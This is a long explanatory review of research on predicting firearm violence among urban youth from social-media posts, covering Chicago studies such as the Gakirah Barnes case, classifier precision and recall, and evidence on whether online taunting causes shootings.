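# Predicting firearm violence among urban youth from social-media posts

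## What is being proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

Efforts to predict firearm violence from social-media posts, most of them American, involve searching what young people post in public for signs that a shooting may be coming. These shootings are a form of what US health officials call community violence, meaning violence between unrelated people outside the home. It accounts for most of the country's homicides, and young Black and Latino people in poor city neighbourhoods suffer the most from it. Social workers, computer scientists, outreach groups, schools and police departments have all worked on the problem, but not all with the same aims.

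In the simplest version of the proposal, software scans public posts and flags those that look aggressive or threatening. Someone who knows the neighbourhood reads the flagged posts and, if one looks like trouble, steps in before anyone fires a gun. Desmond Patton, a professor of social work now at the University of Pennsylvania, has led much of the research. He described the idea to VICE as an alert on a phone or computer that tells a worker two young men are in a tense exchange on Twitter, so the worker can call one of them and ask him to come in for a minute. In a report carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2015), he spoke of sending "triggers" to social workers and violence workers who were already embedded in these neighbourhoods and could keep using their existing methods. According to *When Words on Twitter Trigger Real-World Violence* (Martineau, 2017), Patton's team hoped to run its software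 on live Twitter and Facebook feeds, and Cure Violence, a Chicago-based nonprofit that works to interrupt street disputes, would interpret the flagged posts and decide how to intervene.

The current version of the proposal keeps the same basic form and adds conditions. In *Addressing the Role of Social Media in Catalyzing Community Gun Violence*, Abt, Magori and colleagues (2026) drew on a symposium of nearly 70 youth leaders, outreach workers, police, prosecutors and researchers. They recommend AI-assisted early warning systems that communities help to design, with consent, short data retention and separation from the police. They also list "few evaluations of AI-supported interventions" among the gaps in the field, although Patton was already describing the idea on the radio in 2015.

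### Why the idea arose

*Gun Violence in Chicago, 2016* (Kapustin, Ludwig and colleagues, 2017), from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, describes the city's gangs as typically young men from the same block, in intermittent conflict with other blocks over what can look like trivial insults. Those insults often arrive through online posts or videos of drill, a style of rap about local violence. An earlier generation of gangs seems to have fought more over territory and drug sales. Patton told the Associated Press, in *Professor studies Twitter behavior of killed gang member*, that by the time the two sides meet in person, the argument has already taken place online, and they arrive with guns and friends.

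Outreach programmes developed around face-to-face mediation, and they could not read everything posted online. Patton, McKeown and colleagues (2016), in *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence*, give the volume of posts as a reason for building software. The account they studied most closely, which belonged to a teenager, held over 27,000 tweets from about 28 months, or roughly thirty a day.

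Chicago recorded 764 homicides in 2016, 58 percent more than the year before, and non-fatal shootings rose by 43 percent. Some city leaders, including the police superintendent, suggested that social-media posts were contributing, and Patton, who recounts this in an essay for The Trace (2017), thought they had a point. The Crime Lab's figures give that explanation little support. Kapustin and his co-authors had no way to measure social-media use, and they call the cause of the surge a puzzle. The cause must have changed abruptly near the end of 2015, because homicides in January 2016 were 67 percent higher than in the previous January, but online taunting was years old by then. Police also attributed a smaller share of the 2016 homicides to altercations (64 percent, down from 74). If insults had driven the increase, one would expect that share to rise, unless the police had changed how they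 recorded motives. The surge explains why people wanted a new tool, but it is poor evidence that social-media posts were what it should monitor.

### Internet banging and the case of Gakirah Barnes

The research line is older than the surge. Patton dates his interest to a feud between Chicago rappers in 2012, in which the lesser-known of the two tweeted his location and died there within hours, after which his rival mocked him on Twitter. The following year Patton, Eschmann and Butler (2013), in *Internet banging*, gave the behaviour its name. Internet banging, or cyberbanging, means the use of social media by people who appear to belong to gangs to do any of these things:

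- promote their gang or show interest in its activity;
- gain notoriety by reporting a part in a violent act or announcing one to come;
- share information about rivals, or make contact with gang members elsewhere.

This conceptual article drew on news reports, songs and videos, and did not measure how often such posts end in violence. It did note that new members boast of crimes they may not have committed, and that some of the loudest posters, the "wannabes", may belong to no gang. This difficulty has persisted in the field ever since.

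The work's central case is Gakirah Barnes, who grew up in Woodlawn, on Chicago's South Side. Her father was shot dead before her first birthday, and at 14 she fell in with a local faction of the Gangster Disciples, one of the city's large gangs. The claim that she shot as many as 20 rivals rests only on rumour. In *Gang violence on the digital street*, Patton, Lane and colleagues (2016) reconstruct her last two weeks. On 29 March 2014 a Chicago police officer shot and killed a close friend of hers, known as Lil B. She posted threats against the police and against rivals. On 11 April her account gave the address of an apartment where her group spent time, with a picture of her and her friends on the steps of a house. Later that day someone fatally shot her a few blocks away, when she was 17. The Gun Violence Archive's entry *4-11-2014 Illinois Chicago 3-0* lists two other people wounded in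 the shooting.

(Accounts differ on details. The case study gives Lil B's surname as Patterson and has Barnes renaming her account @TyquanAssassin in his memory. The paper with McKeown names him as Raason Shaw and traces the handle to Tyquan Tyler, a friend who died in 2013, which fits the handle better.)

The team read 408 tweets, mentions and replies by hand, covering the period from Lil B's death to a week after Barnes's, and then 2,142 more from the five accounts that wrote to her most. They found threats and taunts, and a lot of mourning. Patton pays more attention to one post about her pain than to any threat. At 2:41 a.m., eight days before she died, Barnes wrote that the pain was "unbearable". According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Social work meets social media*, Patton asked what might have happened if someone in a position to help had seen her suffering. When VICE asked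 whether a gang member of her reputation would have accepted help, he said he did not know, but that it was worth trying anyway.

Patton, McGregor and Slutkin (2018) write in *Youth Gun Violence Prevention in a Digital Age* that her address post "directed the perpetrators to her exact location", but this is an inference from the timing. She died in an area where her group was well known, and rivals could perhaps have found her without Twitter. According to the case study itself, posting a location may draw rivals in or warn them off. Researchers examined her account because she had died, and her case can't show how many other teenagers posted the same mixture of grief, guns and street names that spring and neither shot anyone nor got shot.

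### From post to shooting

Several separate events connect a hostile post to a shooting: the post is aggressive, its author means it, the target sees it, someone (the author, the target or a friend of either) acts on it, and that person uses a gun.

Most systems test only whether a post is aggressive. The early software from Patton and McKeown's team, for example, sorted tweets into aggression, grief and other. Its aggression category included insults, threats, bragging, wariness of danger and defiance of authority. (Later datasets use the label "loss" for much of the grief category.) A program could reproduce those labels without error and still leave open whether any of the people posting intended harm.

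People who post threats often do not carry them out, and the case study notes that most threats against the police come to nothing. But a threat can lead to violence even if the poster does not mean it, because the target responds to what he believes. The 2013 article on internet banging warns that others may take a wannabe's post as a personal threat and start real violence over it. An outreach worker therefore has reason to care about an empty boast that a rival is likely to take seriously, while a police officer who treats the boast's author as a would-be shooter may have the wrong person. Barnes, for example, is well known in this literature both as someone who threatened others and as someone who died.

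The easiest link to check is whether the target sees the post. Gang members typically keep their accounts public, so rivals, police, relatives and teachers can see their posts. Barnes's circle often tagged several opponents in one tweet.

The last links depend on things outside the text, such as access to guns. In 2016, Chicago's rate of homicide without a gun was 2.7 per 100,000 residents, close to New York's 1.6, but its gun homicide rate was 25.1, compared with 2.3 in New York. The same insult probably carries a different risk when posted in Chicago than in New York.

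Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four later links in the chain holds half the time, given that the ones before it held. Then one aggressive post in sixteen would end in a shooting (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Half is surely far too high for most of these links, and Abt and colleagues say that most online activity does not lead to violence.

People who describe this work easily move from "this post is aggressive" to "this is a serious threat" to "a shooting will follow", but each claim needs its own evidence. Patton told his old university's magazine that his tool is neither able nor intended to predict crime. Yet in a 2018 article, he, McGregor and Slutkin looked forward to artificial intelligence that might indicate "when, how, and why gun violence may occur", and the radio programme Science Friday introduced his research by asking whether social media could predict when and where the next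 homicide would happen.

### The basic measures

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new posts into categories, here aggressive and not aggressive. Human readers assign the labels, so "aggressive" means only that they judged a post aggressive. For example, the readers might find 10 aggressive posts among 100, while the classifier flags 12 of the same 100.

| | Aggressive | Not aggressive | Total |
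|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose 10 of 100 posts should be flagged, and a program flags 12 posts, 8 of them correctly. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag (8 of 12, or 67 percent). *Recall* is the share of posts needing a flag that got one (8 of 10, or 80 percent). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless posts flagged by mistake (4 of 90, or a little over 4 percent). The *base rate* is the share of all posts that should be flagged (10 of 100, or 10 percent). *Accuracy*, the share of all posts sorted correctly, is 94 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90 percent.

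Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and here four of the 12 alerts a worker has to read are mistakes. The false-positive rate divides the same four mistakes by the 90 harmless posts, most of which no worker ever sees. A seller will naturally prefer to quote the false-positive rate because it makes the mistakes look rarer.

The same 12 flags can also be judged by how well they pick out serious threats. If the 100 posts include one serious threat and the classifier flagged it, recall is 100 percent, but precision drops to 1 in 12, about 8 percent, although the program hasn't changed. If the flags are judged by how well they pick out posts that came before a shooting, there are probably no such posts among any 100. Precision is then zero, and recall can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero.

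### Who acts on the flag

How good a classifier needs to be depends on who receives its alerts. An outreach worker can respond to a weak signal, because a mistaken phone call usually does little harm. The worker can also respond to grief when nobody has made a threat, and Patton's hopes for the Barnes case depend on this kind of response. Too many false alarms would still waste the time the software was meant to save, and young people who feel watched may stop talking.

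Schools have both counsellors and the power to discipline. They reach only part of the problem, because in 2016 people aged 10 to 19 made up 19 percent of Chicago's homicide victims and 25 percent of those arrested for homicide. Schools and colleges have bought scanning services too. One service, Social Sentinel, told them it scanned more than a billion posts a day, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center.

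A misread post does the most damage when it reaches the police, because it can lead to surveillance, an arrest or evidence in court. Abt and colleagues therefore insist on keeping early warning separate from law enforcement, to avoid what Patton calls "digital stop-and-frisk". But at their symposium, Kevin O'Connor, a retired assistant commissioner of the New York police, wanted officers to take part and share some of what they learn with outreach workers. In a shorter article, *Social Media Fuels Community Violence. Prevention Needs an Upgrade*, Abt, Patton and Richardson (2026) themselves leave the police a role when a threat is credible and imminent. Someone then has to decide when a post meets that standard, and a classifier trained to detect aggression cannot make that decision.

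Planned mass shootings, such as the 2018 attack on a school in Parkland, Florida, pose a different problem. Their warning signs are mostly signs of preparation, such as a stated plan or an interest in earlier attacks, and the planning may not show in public posts at all. *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (ABC News, 2026) reports that prosecutors want AI companies to do more to stop people using their services to plan gun violence. Shootings in Chicago mostly grow out of disputes, and 77 percent of the city's gun homicides and shootings in 2016 took place in a street or an alley. The warning signs there appear in exchanges between two sides, often after a death, and there may be only hours to intervene.

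## Whether online taunting leads to shootings

Young people in feuding groups insult each other online, and some of their feuds end in shootings. Researchers disagree about how much the insults contribute. Abt and colleagues call online disputes a significant driver of violence, and most of the outreach workers and young people researchers have interviewed would agree. The few studies that compare the number of posts with the number of violent incidents find a much weaker link, though they often count the wrong kind of posts or violence.

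### How a post could lead to a shooting

A feud between rappers from rival gangs in Jacksonville, Florida, illustrates several of the proposed mechanisms. According to the shorter article by Abt and colleagues, the two sides carried on the feud through Instagram and YouTube. In February 2026 Hakeem Robinson, who raps as Ksoo, pleaded guilty to killing 16-year-old Adrien Gainer in 2019, a killing he had boasted about on social media. A court had already convicted him in 2025 of murdering Charles McCormick, known as Lil Buck, in 2020. Participants at the symposium that Abt and colleagues describe reviewed the McCormick case using court filings. In that account, Robinson shot McCormick over a diss track (a song that insults a rival) that mentioned Robinson's dead brother.

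Robinson's boast about Gainer came after Gainer's death, so it can't have caused the killing, but the diss track came before McCormick's death and supplied the motive. In 2022 the state attorney, Melissa Nelson, said that both gangs were threatening violence and celebrating it in their drill videos. A video that celebrates one shooting may help provoke another.

The mechanism people mention most often is the size of the audience. *Social Media and Offline Violence* (Babic, Williams and Luker, 2026), a study for London's Violence Reduction Unit, quotes a teenage girl who explained that only people nearby know about an insult made in person, but a post reaches all of the poster's followers. One of the study's cases began with a disagreement between two teenagers. One posted a video about the other, friends on both sides replied, and a girl set up a group chat that others asked to join to see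 what was going on. The original pair settled their disagreement early, but after about two weeks of posts, around 50 young people fought.

An audience also makes a taunt harder to ignore. Patton, Pyrooz and colleagues (2019), in *When Twitter Fingers Turn to Trigger Fingers*, showed young men in Chicago a tweet in which Gakirah Barnes wrote that people who insulted her behind her back would never do it to her face. One 18-year-old answered as if she had written it to him. He said she was "stranding" him, which the researchers take to mean that she left him no choice but to retaliate or look weak.

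Mocking the dead puts that pressure on the dead person's friends and relatives. The dispute is also hard to settle, because the dead person can't accept an apology. Abt and colleagues, drawing on research by Caitlin Elsaesser, list disrespect to a loved one, disrespect to the reader and romantic conflict as the three usual subjects of posts that lead to violence.

Posting a location gives a rival an opportunity to attack rather than a motive. The deaths of Barnes and of the Chicago rapper who tweeted his whereabouts in 2012 are possible examples. Young men in Chicago call someone caught off guard "lacking", and a live video from a street corner can show any rivals watching that the person filming is off guard.

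Phones also remove the time people once had to calm down. Teachers in London told Babic and colleagues about Monday-morning fights that followed a weekend of online argument. A 17-year-old in the study, who survived a stabbing by a boy he had fallen out with about five years earlier, said that people posting and "instigating" had kept the quarrel going.

In *When Calls for Vengeance Go Online*, published in SAPIENS, Princeton anthropologist Laurence Ralph describes a similar case. In 2014 San Francisco police arrested Luis Alberto Quiñonez, a 14-year-old known as Sito, after the fatal stabbing of another boy, Rashawn Williams. Video showed that Sito had not killed him, and he was released after nearly five months. By then Rashawn's family had posted a petition about the "killer in custody", which about 2,000 people signed. Nearly a year later someone shot and killed Sito's companion, who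 had done the stabbing, and an Instagram user tagged Sito in a post about the memorial. Sito was notified of every like and comment, including one that read "1 down. 1 to go." In September 2019 Rashawn's younger brother Julius killed Sito.

Ralph believes that digital media played as large a role in the death as the bullets did, but he concedes that Sito might have been a target without it. His own account supports that possibility, since Julius had seen the stabbing himself at age 12 and did not need a petition to learn who was there.

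Resharing a video of a fight spreads it to people who were not there and keeps reminding those who were. A youth justice worker in London described a girl with neurodevelopmental needs who believed that winning a fight would end the matter. The videos stayed online, friends of the girls she had fought came looking for her, and she had to fight again. The authorities eventually moved her out of the area because people recognised her in the street. Such footage travels widely in poor neighbourhoods. Walsh, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Somebody's Gonna Go Home and Put it on Facebook*, surveyed 150 young people aged 12 to 17, nearly all of them Black, in three low-income communities in a south-eastern American city. Twenty-four percent said that in the past three months they had seen someone from their own community being shot, on social media or an online news site. The researchers did not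 ask whether anyone who saw such a shooting later took part in one.

Posts may also lead young people to carry weapons, even when they have no particular enemy in mind. One young man in the London study linked his arrest for carrying a knife to a long run of insults from people he barely knew or could not identify. Michelle Lyttle Storrod, a criminologist who spoke at the symposium, described gangs that use images and voice notes to blackmail young people into carrying weapons.

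All of this can happen without the internet. Kenyon Coates, a Chicago drill rapper on the symposium's youth panel, said of the years from 2012 to 2025 that "it ain't really a difference", because each generation tries to outdo the last. Social media may add speed and reach.

### What people in these neighbourhoods report

Patton and colleagues wanted to know which posts young men in Chicago take as a prelude to violence. They recruited interviewees through violence-prevention programmes and then through those interviewees' friends. The abstract describes a sample of 17 Black males aged 14 to 24 with past or present gang involvement. But the body of the article describes Black and Latino participants, and its table of ratings has 31 rows, so it is unclear how many people the results represent.

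Each interviewee looked at 15 of Barnes's tweets, which the researchers had picked because they seemed threatening or aggressive. The researchers then scored each answer on a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0 for venting, such as grief or frustration;
- 1 for dissing, which humiliates someone;
- 2 for calling out, which challenges someone to respond;
- 3 for a direct threat.

The young men saw little threat in eight of the 15 tweets that had worried the academics, rating them below 1 on average. In the highest-scoring tweet, at 2.3, Barnes announced that she was taking a crate of guns to a rival gang's territory. In 70 percent of answers, the young men treated it as a direct threat, but in 20 percent they identified it as rap lyrics, and one 20-year-old thought he knew whose. They disagreed most about a tweet Barnes wrote after the police killed her friend Lil B. About two thirds read it as a direct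 threat and 28 percent as venting.

A tweet insulting a dead member of a rival gang scored only 1.3, because most interviewees classed it as dissing. The scale ranks posts by how openly they threaten, although the researchers present the scores as the perceived likelihood of violence. A post can provoke a shooting without threatening anyone, and if the Jacksonville court filings are right, an insult to a dead man provoked one. The response also depends on who reads the post. A 23-year-old said of a tweet abusing O Block, a housing complex on the South Side, that someone from there would probably hit back and anyone else would ignore it.

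Nobody checked whether any of the 15 tweets preceded an attack, so the ratings show only what young men expected to happen. All the interviewees were male and came through prevention programmes, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected their answers. Many already knew of Barnes, and her reputation may have made her threats seem more serious.

In a Chicago interview study summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Social Media May Provoke Violent Conflicts, But Can It Prevent Them Too?*, one outreach worker said that young people in gangs value an aggressive profile because it earns them a reputation and provokes rivals. Another traced online confrontation to poverty and to young people's sense that nobody listens to them. In Virginia, a University of Virginia team interviewed 31 adults and 27 young people, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *UVA report targets youth gun violence*. The team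 concluded that young people carry guns mainly out of fear and that social media plays "a pervasive and insidious role" in community gun violence, in the words of the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Social media perpetuates, worsens youth gun violence, report says*.

These witnesses are well placed, but they see a selective set of disputes. Outreach workers spend their time on disputes that have already turned dangerous, and nobody calls them about an insult that everyone had forgotten by the next day. Memory adds another bias. After a shooting, people look back for where it started, and a post is easier to find than a look or a remark in a corridor because it carries a date. NBC10 Philadelphia's *The trigger goes click* reports that officials believe the killing of Shaquille Love, 21, in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, in December 2020 stemmed from something a friend of his had posted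 six months before. They may be right, but other events between the two groups in those six months could have contributed.

The London case studies have this weakness because of their design. Babic and colleagues, with their partners, interviewed or held focus groups with 46 people, including young people, teachers and youth workers. They chose four incidents of harm and traced each one back to its online beginnings. Such a search will usually find some online activity, since nearly all teenagers post. The 17-year-old who survived the stabbing said it would not have happened without social media, but he can't know that.

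Elsaesser's work at least includes conflicts that did not end in a fight. As Abt and colleagues summarise it, a post carries a higher risk when it tags people, draws comments or goes out live. Young people also told her that they avoid violence by turning to friends for support, keeping away from peers they know to be violent, or leaving social media for a while. These too are self-reports, and people may recall the fights they avoided more readily than those they started.

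For *Ballad of the Bullet* (2020), the sociologist Forrest Stuart relied less on recollection and did fieldwork among young men in Chicago gangs who make drill music. He concluded that most of their online threats are performance. In a passage that SAPIENS quotes, he says that a good online reputation can decide whether someone goes hungry or gets a hot meal. The young men therefore have a material reason to look more violent than they are, and some pose with borrowed guns. Looking dangerous can also protect them, because rivals tend to leave them alone.

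In Stuart's account, online taunting can lead to violence only when a rival calls a young man's bluff or catches him off guard and unwilling to fight, especially if someone is filming. The young man must then retaliate or lose the reputation he has built. A teenage boy in the London study described a milder version of this pressure. He said people act like someone else on social media and then feel they have to live up to that person in real life.

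If Stuart is right, the wording of a threat is a poor guide to danger, and whether someone is about to test the threat matters more. But his evidence comes from a few groups in one city, and young men may hide their part in a shooting even from a researcher who knows them well.

### Counting posts and violence

Hyatt, Densley and Roman (2021), in *Social Media and the Variable Impact of Violence Reduction Interventions*, studied 14 Philadelphia gangs in a focused deterrence programme between 2013 and 2016. In such programmes, officials meet gang members face to face, warn them that the whole group will be punished if any member shoots someone, and offer help to those who stop. Shootings in the target areas fell relative to similar neighbourhoods, but three of the gangs shot more people than before. The researchers asked whether those gangs behaved differently online.

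They correlated the change in each gang's shootings with several measures of its social-media activity. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure of the gang's online activity | Correlation with the change in shootings | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Violent tone of its posts overall | 0.99 | Yes, at 5 percent |
| Posts showing guns, drugs or cash, without threats | 0.97 | Yes, at 5 percent |
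| Share of leaders and prominent members online | 0.89 | Only at 10 percent |
| Overall level of use | 0.88 | Only at 10 percent |
| Threats to police | 0.51 | No |
| Threats to rivals | 0.39 | No |
| Online feuds | 0.35 | No |
| Estimated share of posts that were violent | −0.45 | No |

The number of posts a gang made and who posted them were associated with more shootings, but direct threats were not. Hyatt and his co-authors suggest that rivals dismiss threats as posturing, which agrees with Stuart, and that constant online chatter may drown out the programme's message.

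These numbers are weak evidence. The researchers had only 14 gangs and held six other things constant, including each gang's size, average age and number of rivals. With so little data, a correlation close to 1 is easy to get by chance. The figure for threats to rivals is positive but not significant, which in such a small sample does not mean that threats are harmless. The scores for violent tone and for the share of violent posts ought to rise together, but one has a correlation of almost +1 and the other has a negative correlation. The information about the gangs' posts came from law enforcement, and officers who knew which gangs were shooting may have judged those gangs' posts more harshly. The researchers also point out that gangs that show off guns and cash may just be the more criminal ones.

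The London study used far more posts. Babic and colleagues asked whether days with more violent talk on X, formerly Twitter, also had more violence. Between May 2024 and April 2025 they collected 138,355 posts from Greater London by searching for violent content, such as hashtags for fight videos or the word "fight" near "knife", "street" or "gang". They removed retweets, which made up about 80 percent of the posts. An OpenAI content-moderation program then classified 10,978 of the remaining 28,079 posts as violent.

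They compared each day's share of violent posts with the number of violent offences that the Metropolitan Police recorded that day with at least one suspect under 25. This covered 220 days, from late September 2024 to the end of April 2025. Their model was a Poisson regression, a common method for daily counts, and had this form:

log(expected offences) = *a* + *b* × (share of harmful posts) + controls

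The researchers controlled for the day of the week, the trend over time, the mix of victims and suspects, and how busy X was that day. The number *b* measures how strongly offences rise as harmful posts make up a larger share of the conversation. The researchers found no reliable association between violent posts and offences.

The same kind of model did show a same-day association between misogynistic posts and recorded violence against women and girls (*b* = 0.354). Days when the misogynistic share of posts was ten percentage points higher had about 3.6 percent more of these offences. Misogynistic posts in the preceding week did not predict offences, and the association did not extend to general violent crime. The data cover victims and suspects of all ages, and the finding has no bearing on gang feuds.

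Babic and her co-authors found no signal for violent posts, which they argue "reflects where escalation happens, not whether it happens". Teenagers quarrel in Snapchat groups and private messages, which the researchers could not collect. This explanation may well be true, but the null result is not evidence for it, because they would also have found no signal if posts had no effect.

The test was badly suited to feuds in other ways too. The searches mostly caught talk about fights, much of it probably from people with no part in any dispute. Dropping retweets removed the resharing that is supposed to spread a conflict. The researchers had planned to link posts and offences by neighbourhood, but X restricted access to location data, so they had to use citywide totals, which would not reveal a quarrel between two housing estates. Most of the offences they counted were probably assaults and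 robberies without a gun. Their result gives reason to doubt that the volume of violent talk in a city can warn of violence, but it helps little in judging a single taunt between two groups.

Molenaar, Weerman and Defoe surveyed 292 people aged 16 to 24 in the Netherlands for *An investigation of the relation between online and offline violence* (2025). Participants reported how much violent content, such as videos of beatings, they saw on social media, both in general and from friends. They also reported their own violence, which could mean hitting or threatening someone or attacking an object. Those who saw more violent content reported more violence of their own. For content in general, this link was stronger among 16- and 17-year-olds than among older participants. Participants whose friends broke rules also reported more violence, but having such friends did not change the strength of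 the link.

The participants were recruited through social media and through the researchers' own friends and relatives, and about 70 percent were women, so the sample is very different from the young men who do most of the shooting in American cities. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether violent videos make people violent or violent people watch more of them and have friends who post them. Molenaar and her co-authors review an earlier study that followed younger children over time. In that study, online friends' support for violence had no independent effect after adjustment for other risks, although changes in that support were associated with changes in the children's own violence.

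Bather, Silver and colleagues (2024), in *Lower social vulnerability is associated with a higher prevalence...*, found that violent crimes involving social media in Prince George's County, Maryland, from 2018 to 2023 were more common in areas with less social disadvantage. Violent crime is a much wider category than shootings, so this is not a finding about gang feuds. It is still a reason not to assume that violence with an online element happens mainly in the poorest neighbourhoods.

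No study with a sizeable sample has followed online taunts over time to see which ones lead to shootings. The abstract of *Words matter when gangs cyberbang* (2026), which presents a new model for predicting violence from gang members' posts, still describes a gap in knowledge about which posts are credible signals. Abt and colleagues do not fill this gap, because their paper reviews earlier research and reports what symposium speakers said, without new measurements. Its statement that many if not most rivalries now have an online component rests on a 2014 review. Even if that is correct, most rivalries presumably also have a component at school or on the street, so the statement does not by itself show that online taunting leads to shootings.

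### Cause, reflection or both

The best evidence that posts cause violence comes from cases in which the online quarrel outlived or replaced the original one. The two London teenagers had already made peace when 50 people fought over their argument, and it is hard to see what else but the posts and the group chat brought the crowd there. In Jacksonville, the insult that led to McCormick's death was itself online content. If someone had insulted Robinson's brother in the street instead, fewer people would have heard it, and Robinson might have let it go.

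Another interpretation is that people who are already enemies taunt each other online, and some of them would have shot each other anyway. A killing can lead to both angry posts and revenge, so posts can come before a shooting without causing it. This would fit the finding that grief posts tend to precede aggressive ones, and the fact that online taunting in Chicago began years before homicides jumped in 2016. In Philadelphia, the gangs whose shootings rose were on average larger than the others, with younger members and more active rivals. Any of these differences could explain both the posting and the shooting.

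Babic and her co-authors say social media both reflects harm and drives it, and some combination of the two is the most plausible reading. An old grievance may supply the motive for a shooting, while a post determines when someone acts on it or against whom. It is harder to say how many shootings would not have happened without the posts, and nobody has an estimate.

Online taunts could help forecast shootings, even day by day, whether they contribute to the violence or only reflect a conflict. An outreach worker who learns of a dispute from a post can mediate in either case. But removing posts or slowing their spread will prevent shootings only if the posts help cause them.

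Researchers could learn more by starting from taunts instead of shootings. They could record every public insult between known rival groups for a year, track what follows each one, and compare the weeks after an insult with the same groups' quiet weeks. This would correct for selection and give the share of taunts that come before violence. It would not show whether taunts cause shootings, because a week of heightened conflict between two groups will produce more of both.

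Testing whether taunts themselves lead to shootings requires something unrelated to the feud to change what people can post or see, as network failures do. Babic and her co-authors describe research by Müller and Schwarz in Germany, who found that anti-refugee posts on Facebook were associated with more attacks on refugees. Facebook outages weakened the link by 18 percent and internet outages by 53 percent. This method would be harder to apply to shootings, because they are much rarer than such attacks and most outages are short. X went down on one day of the London study, but the researchers only checked that excluding that day did not change their result for misogynistic posts.

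A randomised trial would better show whether taunting leads to shootings. A platform could slow the resharing of flagged taunts in randomly chosen feuds, leave the other feuds alone, and compare the number of shootings in each group. Sending mediators to randomly chosen feuds would test whether mediation works, but not what the posts contribute, because mediators deal with the feud itself. The trial would have to be very large. If one flagged feud in a hundred led to a shooting and slowing the posts halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 feuds in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only the platforms could run it. The organisers of the 2025 symposium invited Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and other social-media companies, but only one attended and none would speak on the record.

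## Collecting posts and deciding what they mean

To train a classifier on posts like those of Gakirah Barnes, researchers must first collect the posts and label what each one means. Patton's lab, then at Columbia University, did most of this work for Chicago, and other researchers have built on the same few hundred Twitter accounts. The classifier reproduces the labellers' judgements, including their mistakes.

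### Whose posts

The Columbia team started from Barnes's account, found the 14 people who mentioned and replied to her most, and followed links outward from their accounts. This is snowball sampling, which sociologists use to reach people who are hard to find by asking each participant to name another. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes the online version, in which a researcher looks through one user's posts for references to others who seem to have similar gang ties. The team found 214 users this way. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team picked another 65 from Barnes's followers, using a score from a report on Islamic State supporters on Twitter. The 279 accounts supplied about one million unlabelled tweets. A separate set of 4,936 tweets, by Barnes,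 her main contacts and similar users, was labelled.

The team looked for users who suggested on Twitter that they had a tie to a local gang or crew. Frey and colleagues admit that such a user may be posturing, and that young people pick up gang language from music and friends whether or not they belong to a gang. The snowball sample therefore probably included people outside gangs, such as friends, cousins, classmates and would-be rappers. The team collected the tweets in February 2017, nearly three years after Barnes died, and by then some of her followers may have been strangers who had read about her. The sample leaves out gang members who rarely post or who had no link to her circle. It covers one network of people within Chicago neighbourhoods with high gang activity, although Chang and colleagues call it representative of Twitter dialogue among young people in those neighbourhoods.

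Chang and colleagues also collected posts by location, gathering about 800,000 tweets from people who had posted from the part of the South Side where these gangs are based. This sample is broader, since it includes shop workers, students and anyone else who tweets there, but it leaves out gang members who keep their location off. The researchers used each collection to teach a classifier how words are used before training it on the labelled posts. With the location sample, the classifier scored 62.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, about the same as with no preparation (62.9). A collection of 1.1 million tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, did no better (61.2). The snowball sample raised the score to 67.2, but the labelled posts came from the same network, so that sample was bound to resemble them more closely.

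Keyword collection reaches people all over the country, most of whom have nothing to do with any feud. To test whether Twitter could track gun deaths by state, Singh, Gresenz and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Social Media Data as a Resource for Firearm Research*, searched for more than 200 gun-related words and hashtags and gathered over 2.3 million tweets from 2017 and 2018. They removed spam using a blacklist of more than two million web addresses, and they left out tweets about places that had just had a mass shooting, because one such event draws far more comment than other deaths. The median correlation across states between the monthly number of tweets about gun deaths and the number of deaths was still below 0.1. Changes from one month to the next matched better, at about 0.3.

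A keyword search would also miss much of what gang-involved young people write. In the Chicago tweets, a clapping-hands emoji can mean shooting someone. A user who writes that he is "smoking" a named person may be naming his marijuana after a dead rival to boast of a killing. Patton, McKeown and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper that vocabulary differs between cities, neighbourhoods and even cliques, so a keyword list that works for one gang may be useless for another.

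Chang and colleagues describe an attempt by Balasuriya and colleagues (2016) to identify gang members automatically by collecting their Twitter profiles and training classifiers on the tweets and account details. These classifiers can learn only how people who look like gang members present themselves, so a boy who copies drill rappers may look more like a gang member than an actual member who keeps quiet.

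In the doctoral dissertation *Use of Gang Member Social Media Postings to Detect Violent Crime*, Fowler (2020) assumed that the account holders were gang members. Fowler started with the IDs of tweets that Chang's team had labelled, recovered 92 accounts, downloaded 143,700 of their tweets from 2014 to 2018 and automatically marked every tweet as gang-affiliated. Fowler defends the five-year window partly on the ground that people stay in gangs for less than three years on average, though some stay for up to seven. But that average counts against so long a window, because many of the 92, if they ever belonged to a gang, had probably left it by 2018, and any tweets they posted that year about work or their children were still marked as gang-affiliated.

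### The platform researchers could reach

All of these datasets come from Twitter, now X, which researchers chose mainly because they could get its data rather than because young people quarrelled there most. Most accounts were public, and Twitter's API let software request posts in bulk. Under the terms Singh and colleagues describe, researchers had to respect users' reasonable expectation of privacy and could not build commercial services on the data. Frey and colleagues explain that Facebook's privacy settings and Snapchat's disappearing posts made those platforms hard to study.

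In 2023 Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, ended free access to its API and closed its programme for academic researchers. Researchers can still pay for posts, and the London study described earlier drew on X after the change. The change also makes old studies harder to repeat. Researchers usually share only tweet IDs, so anyone who wants the text has to request it from the platform. Fowler rebuilt a dataset that way. A team that tried it now would have to pay, and could not recover tweets that users had since deleted.

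Young people's disputes have also moved to other platforms, and the feuds described in the previous section ran mostly through Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat. Researchers cannot read private messages on any platform. In April 2015, Twitter began letting users send direct messages to people who did not follow them, which Fowler lists among the events that might affect the link between tweets and crime. After that change, a user could threaten a rival privately even if the rival did not follow them.

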